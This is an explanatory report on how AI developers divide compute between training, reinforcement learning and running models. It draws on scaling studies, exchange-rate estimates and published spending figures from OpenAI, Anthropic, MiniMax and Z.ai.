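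Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the budget between generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. They trained open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and varied the split while keeping total compute roughly constant. With simple rules for scoring, the best runs of the 3-billion-parameter model used about 72 percent of compute for updates and almost all the rest for generating attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model instead, the best share for updates fell to about 44 percent, because scoring used a noticeable part of the budget.

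Those were the best runs by the score each system used in training. When Wilhelm and Kao tested the models on separate mathematics problems, the runs with the most updating often did best under every scoring method. Their experiments used exactly two attempts per problem and trained small add-on components instead of the whole model. We therefore can't infer much from the percentages about a large company training agents on long tasks, although the same three uses would compete for compute.

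### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies confirmed the effect on stronger models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems, once the researchers chose a good search method. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on the same problems and on the AIME mathematics exam. The best method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

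Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion after generating over 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. They compared common methods and found that none was always best. For a given type of model, the best achievable performance rose steadily with the compute budget.

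The philosopher Toby Ord finds in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that 100 times as much inference commonly raises a score from about 20 to 80 percent. He sees this in the results of o1 on AIME, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the exam, and several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in inference in the middle of the score range, close to the 25 points in the mixed collection above. Ord notes that some combinations of model, method and benchmark improve more slowly or level off below 80 percent.

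The number of tokens needed to reach a given score also changes from one model to the next. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, needed about three times as many tokens as its successor GPT-5 to get the same results on two benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports a larger difference on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score.

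### Checkers, plateaus and logarithmic gains

Without a reliable checker, most of the benefit of repeated sampling disappears. Brown and colleagues tested the smaller Llama model on a set of mathematics problems and found that it produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 percent of them with 100 attempts each, and for 98.4 percent with 10,000. But their best method of choosing an answer, by majority vote or a scoring model, improved only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. If a model gives the right answer 2 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 10 percent of the time, a majority vote will usually pick the wrong one, and more attempts make that more likely.

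Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. Suppose 2 percent of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about two thirds, are right. If it accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones, only 29 percent are right. More attempts don't improve these shares. Tests for code can also be wrong. Brown's team found inconsistent tests in 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems. In the set of programming contest problems, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

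Results on mathematics and code apply less to work that has no quick test, which may include a lawyer's advice or a manager's plan. If a person has to read a hundred drafts to find the best one, the extra attempts save little labour.

Some tasks also remain out of reach. If p is zero, so is coverage, and Brown's team found this with Pythia, a family of small models that solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord writes that many methods reach a plateau that further inference cannot exceed. He adds that developers were quickly pushing these plateaus back, and that OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

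Even where there is no plateau, each further gain soon requires a lot more compute if the gain per OOM is constant. At 30 percentage points per OOM, raising a success rate from 20 to 50 percent takes ten times the original compute, and reaching 80 percent takes a hundred times. The second step therefore adds 90 times the original compute.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of thinking

Ord argues that these costs will significantly hinder AI progress. By his estimate, the reinforcement learning that produced the first reasoning models raised total training compute by only about 1 percent, but the models then used chains of thought about 30 times longer. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for the longer reasoning again each time someone uses it.

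Ord also does not expect reinforcement learning to provide an alternative that takes little compute. In OpenAI's o1 charts, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain from 100 times as much inference. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Early increases added little to total training compute because companies started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mainly from models thinking longer and using more compute per answer.

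Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often a more efficient way to improve on tasks that a model can already sometimes solve, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs. But it has doubts about the 10,000 figure, which depends on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers. It also points to a study in which a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much per order of magnitude of compute as GRPO, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3 did.

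Its main objection is that the burden may not last. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models catch up, models reason more concisely and chips improve. In the FrontierMath example, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or by a factor of about 5 per year. If costs fell by a factor of 10 per year, a task that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that very small models may never make good general agents, and that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score is falling rapidly, but notes that much of the progress in the highest scores has relied on more expensive models.

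Ord had already argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every level of performance, but that each further improvement still requires multiplying the compute. The two positions are compatible. If performance rises by 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute and the cost of every level falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a user with a constant budget gains 21 to 30 points a year in the middle of the range. Whether inference costs hold back progress depends on how long prices keep falling, and neither side has the data to settle that.

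It also matters whether the cost per task or the cost per hour of human work is rising. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks what it costs agents to complete the longer tasks they can now do. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an AI may use more compute because it thinks harder about the same task or because it takes on a larger one. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten hours as on one that would take an hour, it hasn't become more expensive per hour of human work.

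In another post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares AI costs with human wages on tasks of a length that a model completes about half the time. It finds that current leading models cost roughly 3 percent as much as humans on these tasks, and that the percentage hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. If this is right, most of the recent increase in inference costs reflects more work per task. The main uncertainty is the cost of the attempts that fail, since an unnoticed failure can cost more than the compute.

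### Many copies or long thinking

A company with a fixed stock of chips can have its agents think briefly about many tasks or at length about fewer. An agent that reasons for 100 times as long uses its share of the chips for 100 times as long, and making 100 attempts at once takes 100 shares. Either way, the company completes one hundredth as many tasks.

As an illustration, take the 60 trillion tokens that the example model could process with the compute left after training. Assume that a short attempt takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 20 percent of the time, and that the success rate follows Ord's pattern:

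| Tokens per task | Success rate | Tasks attempted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 6 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 100,000 | 50% | 600 million | 300 million |
| 1 million | 80% | 60 million | 48 million |

Short attempts solve by far the most tasks if the supply of tasks is unlimited and failures do no harm, but they mostly solve the easy ones. If the company has only 60 million tasks, one short attempt at each solves 12 million, while long thinking solves 48 million. The company could instead use the compute left over from the first short attempts to make more of them, but only if it can check the results. Long thinking is worth most when tasks are hard, few or difficult to check.

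In Forethought's essay, Ord applies this to the first AI systems that can match people at their jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it. Ord argues that if the model needs 100 times as much inference to match people, the company can at first do only 1 percent as many tasks with it. The model may also cost more than the people it could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study it before it changed the economy.

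Falling costs would shorten that period. Starting from Redwood Research's figure of 3 percent of the human wage, a hundredfold increase in inference would raise the cost to three times the wage. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of decline, the cost would fall below the wage again in six to eight months. It would return to its original level in two to three years, or somewhat longer for a company that kept its old chips, because part of the decline comes from better hardware.

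The initial number might not be small either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running leading models at once. If each worker-equivalent needed 100 of those agents, the chips would support 330,000 to 1.7 million worker-equivalents. That would be a large workforce for a research field, though a tiny one for a national economy.

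Prices for the best models may also rise for a while. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long records of earlier steps. People who need the strongest models would then pay more, while most users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. The first AI systems to match people might therefore be used mainly for a few valuable problems, even if their average cost was already below a human wage.

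## How to split a fixed budget between training and running

A developer can use more training compute to reduce the compute needed for running, or the reverse. To decide how to split a fixed budget, the developer needs to know how much of one kind of compute replaces a given amount of the other.

The exchange rate, c, is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference compute that one extra OOM of training compute saves at equal performance. If c is 1, a model with ten times the training compute can do the same tasks equally well with a tenth of the inference compute. If c is 2, it needs only a hundredth. If T is training compute and I is the inference compute used across all the model's tasks, every combination with the same value of Tᶜ × I gives the same performance, as long as c is constant.

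### The cheapest combination

In its article on allocating compute, Epoch AI starts with a company that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for running, with c equal to 1. If the company trains with ten times as much compute, it can run the model with a tenth as much. It then uses 10 + 10 = 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101, and its users notice no difference.

If the company raises training compute by 1 percent, it spends an extra 0.01 × T, but it can then cut running compute by c percent, which saves 0.01 × c × I. The change is worth making if cI is larger than T. If cI is smaller than T, the company should instead use slightly less compute for training and slightly more for running. When T = cI, neither change helps, and training takes c/(1 + c) of the total while running takes 1/(1 + c).

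Larger changes can't lower the total compute either, provided c stays constant. Adding t OOMs of training from that point brings the total to T × 10ᵗ + I × 10⁻ᶜᵗ, which has its only minimum at t = 0. The same split also gives the best performance for a fixed budget. If another split of the same budget performed better, the company could use less compute and still match the original performance, so the original split wouldn't have been the one that needed the least compute.

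Epoch AI works through a case with c = 2 and a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. If the company splits the budget evenly, training and running each get 150. Adding 0.1 OOM of training multiplies the training half by 1.26, and removing 0.2 OOM of running multiplies the other half by 0.63. Performance stays the same, but the total falls to about 283. The formula instead gives 200 to training and 100 to running. From there, the same change raises the total to about 315, and the reverse change raises it to about 317.

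| c | Training share | Running share | Extra compute needed with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 47% |

In the most efficient split, training or running gets more than ten times as much compute as the other only if c is below 0.1 or above 10. The last column compares the compute an even split needs with the least compute that gives the same performance. If c is between 0.5 and 2, a company that divides its compute evenly without knowing c uses at most 6 percent more than it needs to.

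The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so the best training share doesn't depend on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the same split by assuming that accuracy depends on a power of training compute multiplied by a power of the compute used per query. With the same budget and a tenth as many queries, the company should keep its training run the same size and give each query ten times as much compute.

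### Estimates of c from 2021 to 2025

Jones (2021) measured c directly for the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move, and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of a single position. That makes c about 1.18 and the best training share 54 percent.

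Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. Jones suggests this is because a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson extended the Hex experiments in 2023 and compared them with other techniques. For each technique, they estimated how many OOMs of compute a developer could trade on each side before the exchange became too inefficient. Dividing the inference figure by the training figure gives an average c:

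| Technique | Training compute traded (OOMs) | Inference compute traded (OOMs) | Average c | What most models used in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Minimal training |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Mixed |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | Minimal training |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 | Minimal inference |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | Minimal inference |
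| Chain of thought | not measured | not measured | – | Minimal inference |

These averages put the best training share between about 37 and 67 percent. The table is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since made several of the trades it lists by overtraining their models and teaching them to reason at length. It also has no figure for chain of thought, which has become one of the main uses of extra inference. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the large figures for tasks whose answers are easy to check, because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data.

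An average can also hide big differences within one row. In Hex, c was about 1.6 for weak players and 0.7 for strong ones, and the trade-off disappeared as play became perfect. In overtraining, c also falls as the model shrinks. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer that starts with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gets a c of about 5 by shrinking the model to 70 billion parameters at equal loss. The next step, to 50 billion, gives a c of about 1.7, the step to 30 billion gives 0.6, and the step to 20 billion gives 0.2.

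Epoch AI notes that its result depends only on the value of c near the company's current choice. When c varies, the developer should keep adding training while c is greater than T/I, then stop. For example, a developer that expects to serve about 7 trillion tokens should stop between 70 and 50 billion parameters, where training takes a little over 60 percent of the compute.

The value of c also depends on the kind of training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord treats 100 times as much pre-training (the initial training on text) as worth about 1,000 times as much inference, so c is 1.5. He bases this on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, but it is at the high end of their results. At Jones's rate, 100 times the training would replace only 15 × 15 = 225 times the inference. For reinforcement learning, Ord finds that 10 times as much training is worth about three times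 as much inference, so c is about 0.5.

That 0.5 counts only the compute used for reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, increasing this compute tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Cutting inference compute to a third in exchange for 9 percent more training compute gives a c of about 13. If the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, as Ord expects for a model like Grok 4, c drops to about 0.6. A company should therefore have expanded reinforcement learning very quickly at first, and should be far more hesitant to expand it now.

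If both of Ord's rates held and their effects were independent, the best shares would be proportional to 1.5 for pre-training, 0.5 for reinforcement learning and 1 for running. Pre-training would get half the budget, reinforcement learning a sixth and running a third. The reinforcement learning figure is the least certain because Epoch AI raised doubts about it.

### Recent models on GPQA Diamond

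*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates c from public test results of language models. The work was part of a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Such a halt would rely on limits to training compute, and these limits would be less effective if developers could compensate by using more compute for inference.

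The analysis combines results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and grouped the results in each band by the number of tokens used. Averaging the ten best scores in each group gave one curve per band. The analysis then compares the number of tokens at which each curve reaches 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

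Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, which is 14.4 times as many, or 1.16 OOMs more. With c = 1.16, the best training share is about 54 percent, almost the same as for Hex. The post mistakenly gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, which would raise the share only to 58 percent. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the gap was about one OOM, which implies an even split.

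The agreement with Hex may be partly luck. Two models in bands nominally one OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs in training compute, which alone allows values of c from about 0.8 to 2.3. Most training figures for closed models are also estimates. The curves mix models from different years, so some of the gap may come from better methods rather than more compute.

Counting tokens instead of FLOP probably overstates c. A model with ten times the training compute usually has more active parameters, so each token takes more compute to run. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule and increase parameters and data equally, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. It then saves a factor of 14.4 / 3.2 = 4.5 in FLOP, which lowers c to 0.66 and the training share to 40 percent. If they instead keep the model the same size and use all the extra compute to train on more data, c stays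 at 1.16.

Ruiloba Portilla also compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had nine times as much training compute but only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so token counts are a better guide to running compute here. It scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of extra tokens varied by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. This fits what Snell and colleagues found earlier, that extra inference is a poor substitute for a larger model on the hardest problems. A company whose customers bring hard problems should therefore probably put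 more of its budget into training.

### Scaling laws for training and inference together

Comparing finished models can't show how a developer should have trained them if it had known how it would run them. Roberts and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford, address this with their Train-to-Test scaling laws. They add a term for the number of attempts at each task, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

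L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᵍ

L is now the loss on a task, based on the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. Training compute is still 6ND, and inference compute is 2Nk per token position. With a fixed inference budget, halving the model's size therefore doubles the number of attempts. A second version of the law predicts the success rate directly and allows for some questions being harder than others.

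The formula also shows how this changes the best model size. Making a model larger leaves less compute for data and for attempts, so the best size is where

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ + g × G/kᵍ

The Chinchilla rule has only the data term on the right. With the extra term, developers should stop adding parameters sooner and train a smaller model on more data.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions of the law to 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They had trained 21 of these models themselves, on much more data than usual. To test whether the laws could predict such models, they also fitted both to only the other 85. The predictions for the 21 were slightly too optimistic, with average errors of 2.8 and 8.4 percent.

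They then compared models trained with the same compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. It could make 27 attempts and succeeded 49.9 percent of the time. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters, could make only two attempts, and succeeded 27.3 percent of the time. Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. They still did better after further training on three of the tasks, though the best amount of overtraining was somewhat smaller.

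These were very small models on simple tasks. Even the winner scored below 2 percent on three of the eight tasks before the further training. The measure counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, so the advantage of making 27 attempts depends on having a good checker.

The paper sets the training and inference budgets separately, so it doesn't give the best split between them. Its formula can be combined with Epoch AI's result, however. At a given model size, 1 percent more training compute pays for 1 percent more data, and 1 percent more inference compute pays for 1 percent more attempts. The exchange rate is therefore the ratio of the two gains:

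c = (b × B/Dᵇ) / (g × G/kᵍ)

If a given percentage increase in data lowers the loss twice as much as the same percentage increase in attempts, c is 2, and training should get two thirds of the budget. Each further attempt helps less than the last, so c rises as a company makes more attempts, and at some point the company should shift compute back to training.

In the loss formula, the gain from extra attempts doesn't depend on how well the model is trained, but in the version that predicts success rates, it does. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) works out how training changes this gain in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Only the last layer learns, the tasks vary in difficulty, and a perfect checker recognises success. After k attempts, the share of failures is roughly proportional to 1/kᵝ. Cutting failures to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many attempts when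 β is 0.5 and ten times as many when β is 1.

In Levi's model, β rises with the amount of training data. A poorly trained model finds many ordinary tasks hard because of its own errors, which repeated attempts rarely overcome. As training removes those errors, only the inherently hard tasks remain hard, and β levels off at a value that depends on how many of these there are. Levi therefore recommends training until β stops rising, then using the remaining compute for more attempts.

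Levi found this pattern in simulations, in an image classifier, and in a small language model trained on up to 6,309 worked answers to school mathematics problems from a larger model. The theory doesn't cover whole language models, whose abilities change throughout the network, and stronger models may keep making hard tasks easier. The theory also minimises a weighted sum of training error and failures, not the compute needed for a given performance, so it doesn't give a general figure for the share of compute that should go to training. But if its main result carries over, a company with an undertrained model should put more into training than it would if c were constant.

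### Testing the assumptions

The trade-off between training and running has limits, because a search must examine at least one position and a model needs a minimum size to reach a given loss. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the savings from different techniques can add up when the techniques work in different ways, as overtraining and search did in Hex. They expected combinations to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of compute on most tasks. Epoch AI thinks the most plausible way its conclusion could be wrong is that the trade-off ends. Suppose c is 1 until training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP and zero after that, and a company at this limit also uses 10²⁵ FLOP for running. If demand then grows tenfold, more training won't reduce the compute needed for running, so running will take 91 percent of the company's compute.

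If a company misjudges demand, it chooses the wrong T as well as the wrong model size. With c = 1, the ideal response to four times as many tasks is to double both training and running compute, since a better-trained model needs only half as much compute per task (one source of increasing returns to compute). If the company has already trained the model for the lower demand, it uses 25 percent more compute in total than the ideal. The excess is also 25 percent if demand is a quarter of the forecast. It rises to 74 percent for a tenfold error in either direction, and a hundredfold error makes the total five times as large as necessary. A modest error therefore wastes little compute, but demand for AI is hard to forecast even roughly. Epoch AI notes that more efficient models also create new demand by making more uses worthwhile.

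If a better model replaces the current one after half the expected time, the effect is the same as halving demand, and the company has used only about 6 percent more compute than necessary. The rapid fall in the cost of a given capability suggests that models normally have short working lives. A company that expects this should make each training run smaller, because each model will do less work, but it will also train more often. If its budget is constant, training's share of it stays the same.

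A growing company needs a larger share of its compute for training at any one time, because it is training a model for next year's demand while running the current one for today's. If c is 1 and running compute triples with each generation, training the next model takes three times as much compute as running the current one, so training uses 75 percent of the total.

**Chips and prices.** The proof also works with money instead of FLOP, and a company that pays for its chips should use money. Training and running can cost different amounts per FLOP, partly because chips that generate text are often idle while data arrives from memory. Suppose a FLOP of running costs four times as much as a FLOP of training, and c is 1. The company should still spend half its money on each, but four fifths of its FLOP will go to training. Epoch AI mentions that running happens later, when compute is usually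 cheaper, which has the opposite effect.

The formula also assumes that a company can move chips freely between training and running models. If some of its chips are good only for running models, it can't use them for a larger training run when c changes. The formula can still guide what the company buys next, but the current split depends partly on the chips it already owns.

The formula leaves out experiments and other development work, which Epoch AI found can take more compute than the final training run. The best split depends on how the need for this work grows with the final run. If experiments take a fixed 40 percent of the budget and c is 1, the final run and running the model should each get 30 percent. If every FLOP of final training instead requires two FLOP of experiments, training effectively takes three times as much compute, so running the model should get 50 percent, experiments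 33 percent and the final run 17 percent.

Neither version accounts for experiments that find better methods, which reduce the compute needed for both training and running. Including this effect requires a separate exchange rate for research, as it did for reinforcement learning above. None of the measurements described here provides one, so the formula gives the split between the final training run and running the model, but not the share of the whole budget that should go to research.

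## How AI companies divide their compute in practice

The formula for the best split compares the compute for one final training run with the compute that then runs the model, but company accounts divide compute differently. Dolphin Research, which analyses companies for investors, explains that a company records compute used before a model goes on sale as research and development (R&D), and compute that serves paying customers as a cost of sales. R&D therefore includes experiments as well as final training runs, and it can also include the company's own staff using its models.

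### Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models, so running models took 26 percent of the total. The figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and include projections for the last months of the year. OpenAI reportedly spread the cost of some research compute over "multiple years" and counted $1 billion as one year's share. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. If it was three years, the share spent on running models would fall only to 23 percent.

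In autumn 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s (90 percent interval 0.8 to 1.4 million) and used around 44 percent of them, or 480,000, for inference. It gave no interval for the 44 percent. Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, later published figures from audited accounts that he says the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025 and $6.05 billion under "cost of revenue". If both sums were entirely for compute, running models accounted for 36 percent of these payments. That assumption is doubtful, and the payments exclude chips that OpenAI rents from other companies.

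Both figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts these at up to about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them at that upper estimate would raise the share of compute used to run models from 44 to 55 percent. But OpenAI probably can't move those chips to research, so they aren't really part of its decision about how to divide compute.

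Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, which uses Epoch AI's data, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, so inference made up about 40 percent of the two combined. Epoch AI took its figures from press reports, which were partly based on Anthropic's own projections from December 2025.

The figures for 2026 are firmer because Anthropic published a prospectus (an S-1) in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of the year, and free access to its Claude models for at most another 7 percent. That leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44 percent.

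| Company and period | R&D compute | Running models | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025, by chips | 620,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 44% |
| OpenAI, 2025, by payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.9–6.6 billion | $2.4–3.0 billion | 27–34% |

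The newsletter The AI Corner reports chip analyst Dylan Patel's rule of thumb that leading companies have historically used about 60 percent of their compute for training and 40 percent for inference. The 2025 rows are close to that split.

No comparable figures exist for Google and Meta, and outsiders are unsure even how many chips their AI divisions have. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini models. The rest goes to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and to products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that slightly under half of Google's total goes to DeepMind and to running its models. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half its chips for leading-edge AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. It has since shifted towards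 leading-edge AI. The estimates for both companies combine training models with running them.

### Final runs and the rest of research

Epoch AI's March 2026 study estimates what share of R&D spending went to final training runs. Besides OpenAI, it covers MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how many FLOP each final run took. Because companies pay for training before they release a model, the study matches each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

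To convert FLOP into dollars, the study uses

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into the calculations the model needs. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For the example model's 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on chips with a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the formula gives a cost of $14 million to $67 million. Epoch AI ran 50,000 simulations with different values. Each simulation applies one utilisation rate and one price to all models, because Epoch AI reasons that both mostly reflect the market at the time, so errors in them don't cancel out across models.

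The study uses a lower utilisation rate for reinforcement learning because it consists largely of generating text. The rate is 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, the appendix's rate means the same reinforcement learning takes about three times as much chip time.

The last column of this table compares final training runs with inference alone, which is the comparison the formula for the best split was designed for. The column combines the study's results with the inference spending above and, for the Chinese companies, with Voronoi's rounded figures, which may cover slightly different periods.

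| Company | R&D compute | Final runs' share of R&D | Running models | Final runs' share of final runs plus running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion | about 20% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $40 million | about 45% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $10 million | about 70% |

All of these shares are rough. OpenAI's depends heavily on GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At the same range of prices, that training run would have cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. MiniMax's share depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6 to 24, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes the research behind those models.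 Z.ai's total covers only the compute it bought from others. If it also did a lot of research on its own machines, final runs were a smaller share of the true total.

The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, since chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail, and researchers stop to find errors. If OpenAI's other R&D ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for 10 percent of the spending but 18 percent of the FLOP.

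Epoch AI considered whether companies that follow the leaders can skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic says the company also collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai and OpenAI spend similar shares of their compute on experiments, and Epoch AI doesn't think three companies are enough to settle the question.

### Is the split roughly even?

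Most measurements of the exchange rate, c, imply that the best ratio of training compute to running compute is between about 0.5 and 2, so a training share anywhere from 33 to 67 percent would fit the theory.

If all R&D compute counts as training, OpenAI's ratio of spending on training to spending on running models was about 2.8 in 2024 and 1.3 to 1.8 in 2025. Anthropic's was 1.5 in 2025 and 2.0 to 2.8 in the first half of 2026. If only final training runs count, OpenAI's 2024 ratio was about 0.27. OpenAI therefore spent either far too much or far too little on training that year, depending on how it used the $4.5 billion of R&D compute that didn't go to final runs.

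It makes sense to count experiments as training if a bigger final run needs proportionally more of them. In that case, if c is 1 and every dollar of final training requires nine dollars of other research, roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024, the best split is 50 percent for running models, 45 percent for other research and 5 percent for final runs. OpenAI's estimated share for running models in 2025 was close to that, at 44 percent. If research is instead a fixed cost, final runs should get as much as running models does, but OpenAI's got about a quarter as much. The truth is probably between these cases, because some experiments prepare for a particular run while others produce methods the company will use for years.

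The other difficulty is reinforcement learning, because training the model this way includes running it to generate attempts. No company has published how much compute this takes. Anthropic would have used half its compute to run models in the first half of 2026 if only a quarter to a third of its R&D compute went to such attempts, generating training data and internal use. That is quite plausible, since generation can take most of the compute for reinforcement learning.

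AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company in 2027 will use 20 percent of its compute for outside customers, about the same for training runs, 35 percent for experiments, 20 percent for generating training data and 5 to 10 percent for running AI systems that do research. On these figures, running models takes a fifth of the compute if only customer use is counted, but nearly half if generating training data and running AI researchers are included.

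The data therefore support rough parity only loosely. When all R&D is compared with serving customers, the two leading companies have leaned towards R&D but stayed within a factor of three of an even split. MiniMax and Z.ai lean further, with R&D shares of about 78 and 95 percent. These figures are a weak test of the theory, because a company can be some way from the best split and need little extra compute. If c is 1, a company that uses 27 percent of its compute for running needs only 13 percent more in total than one with an even split.

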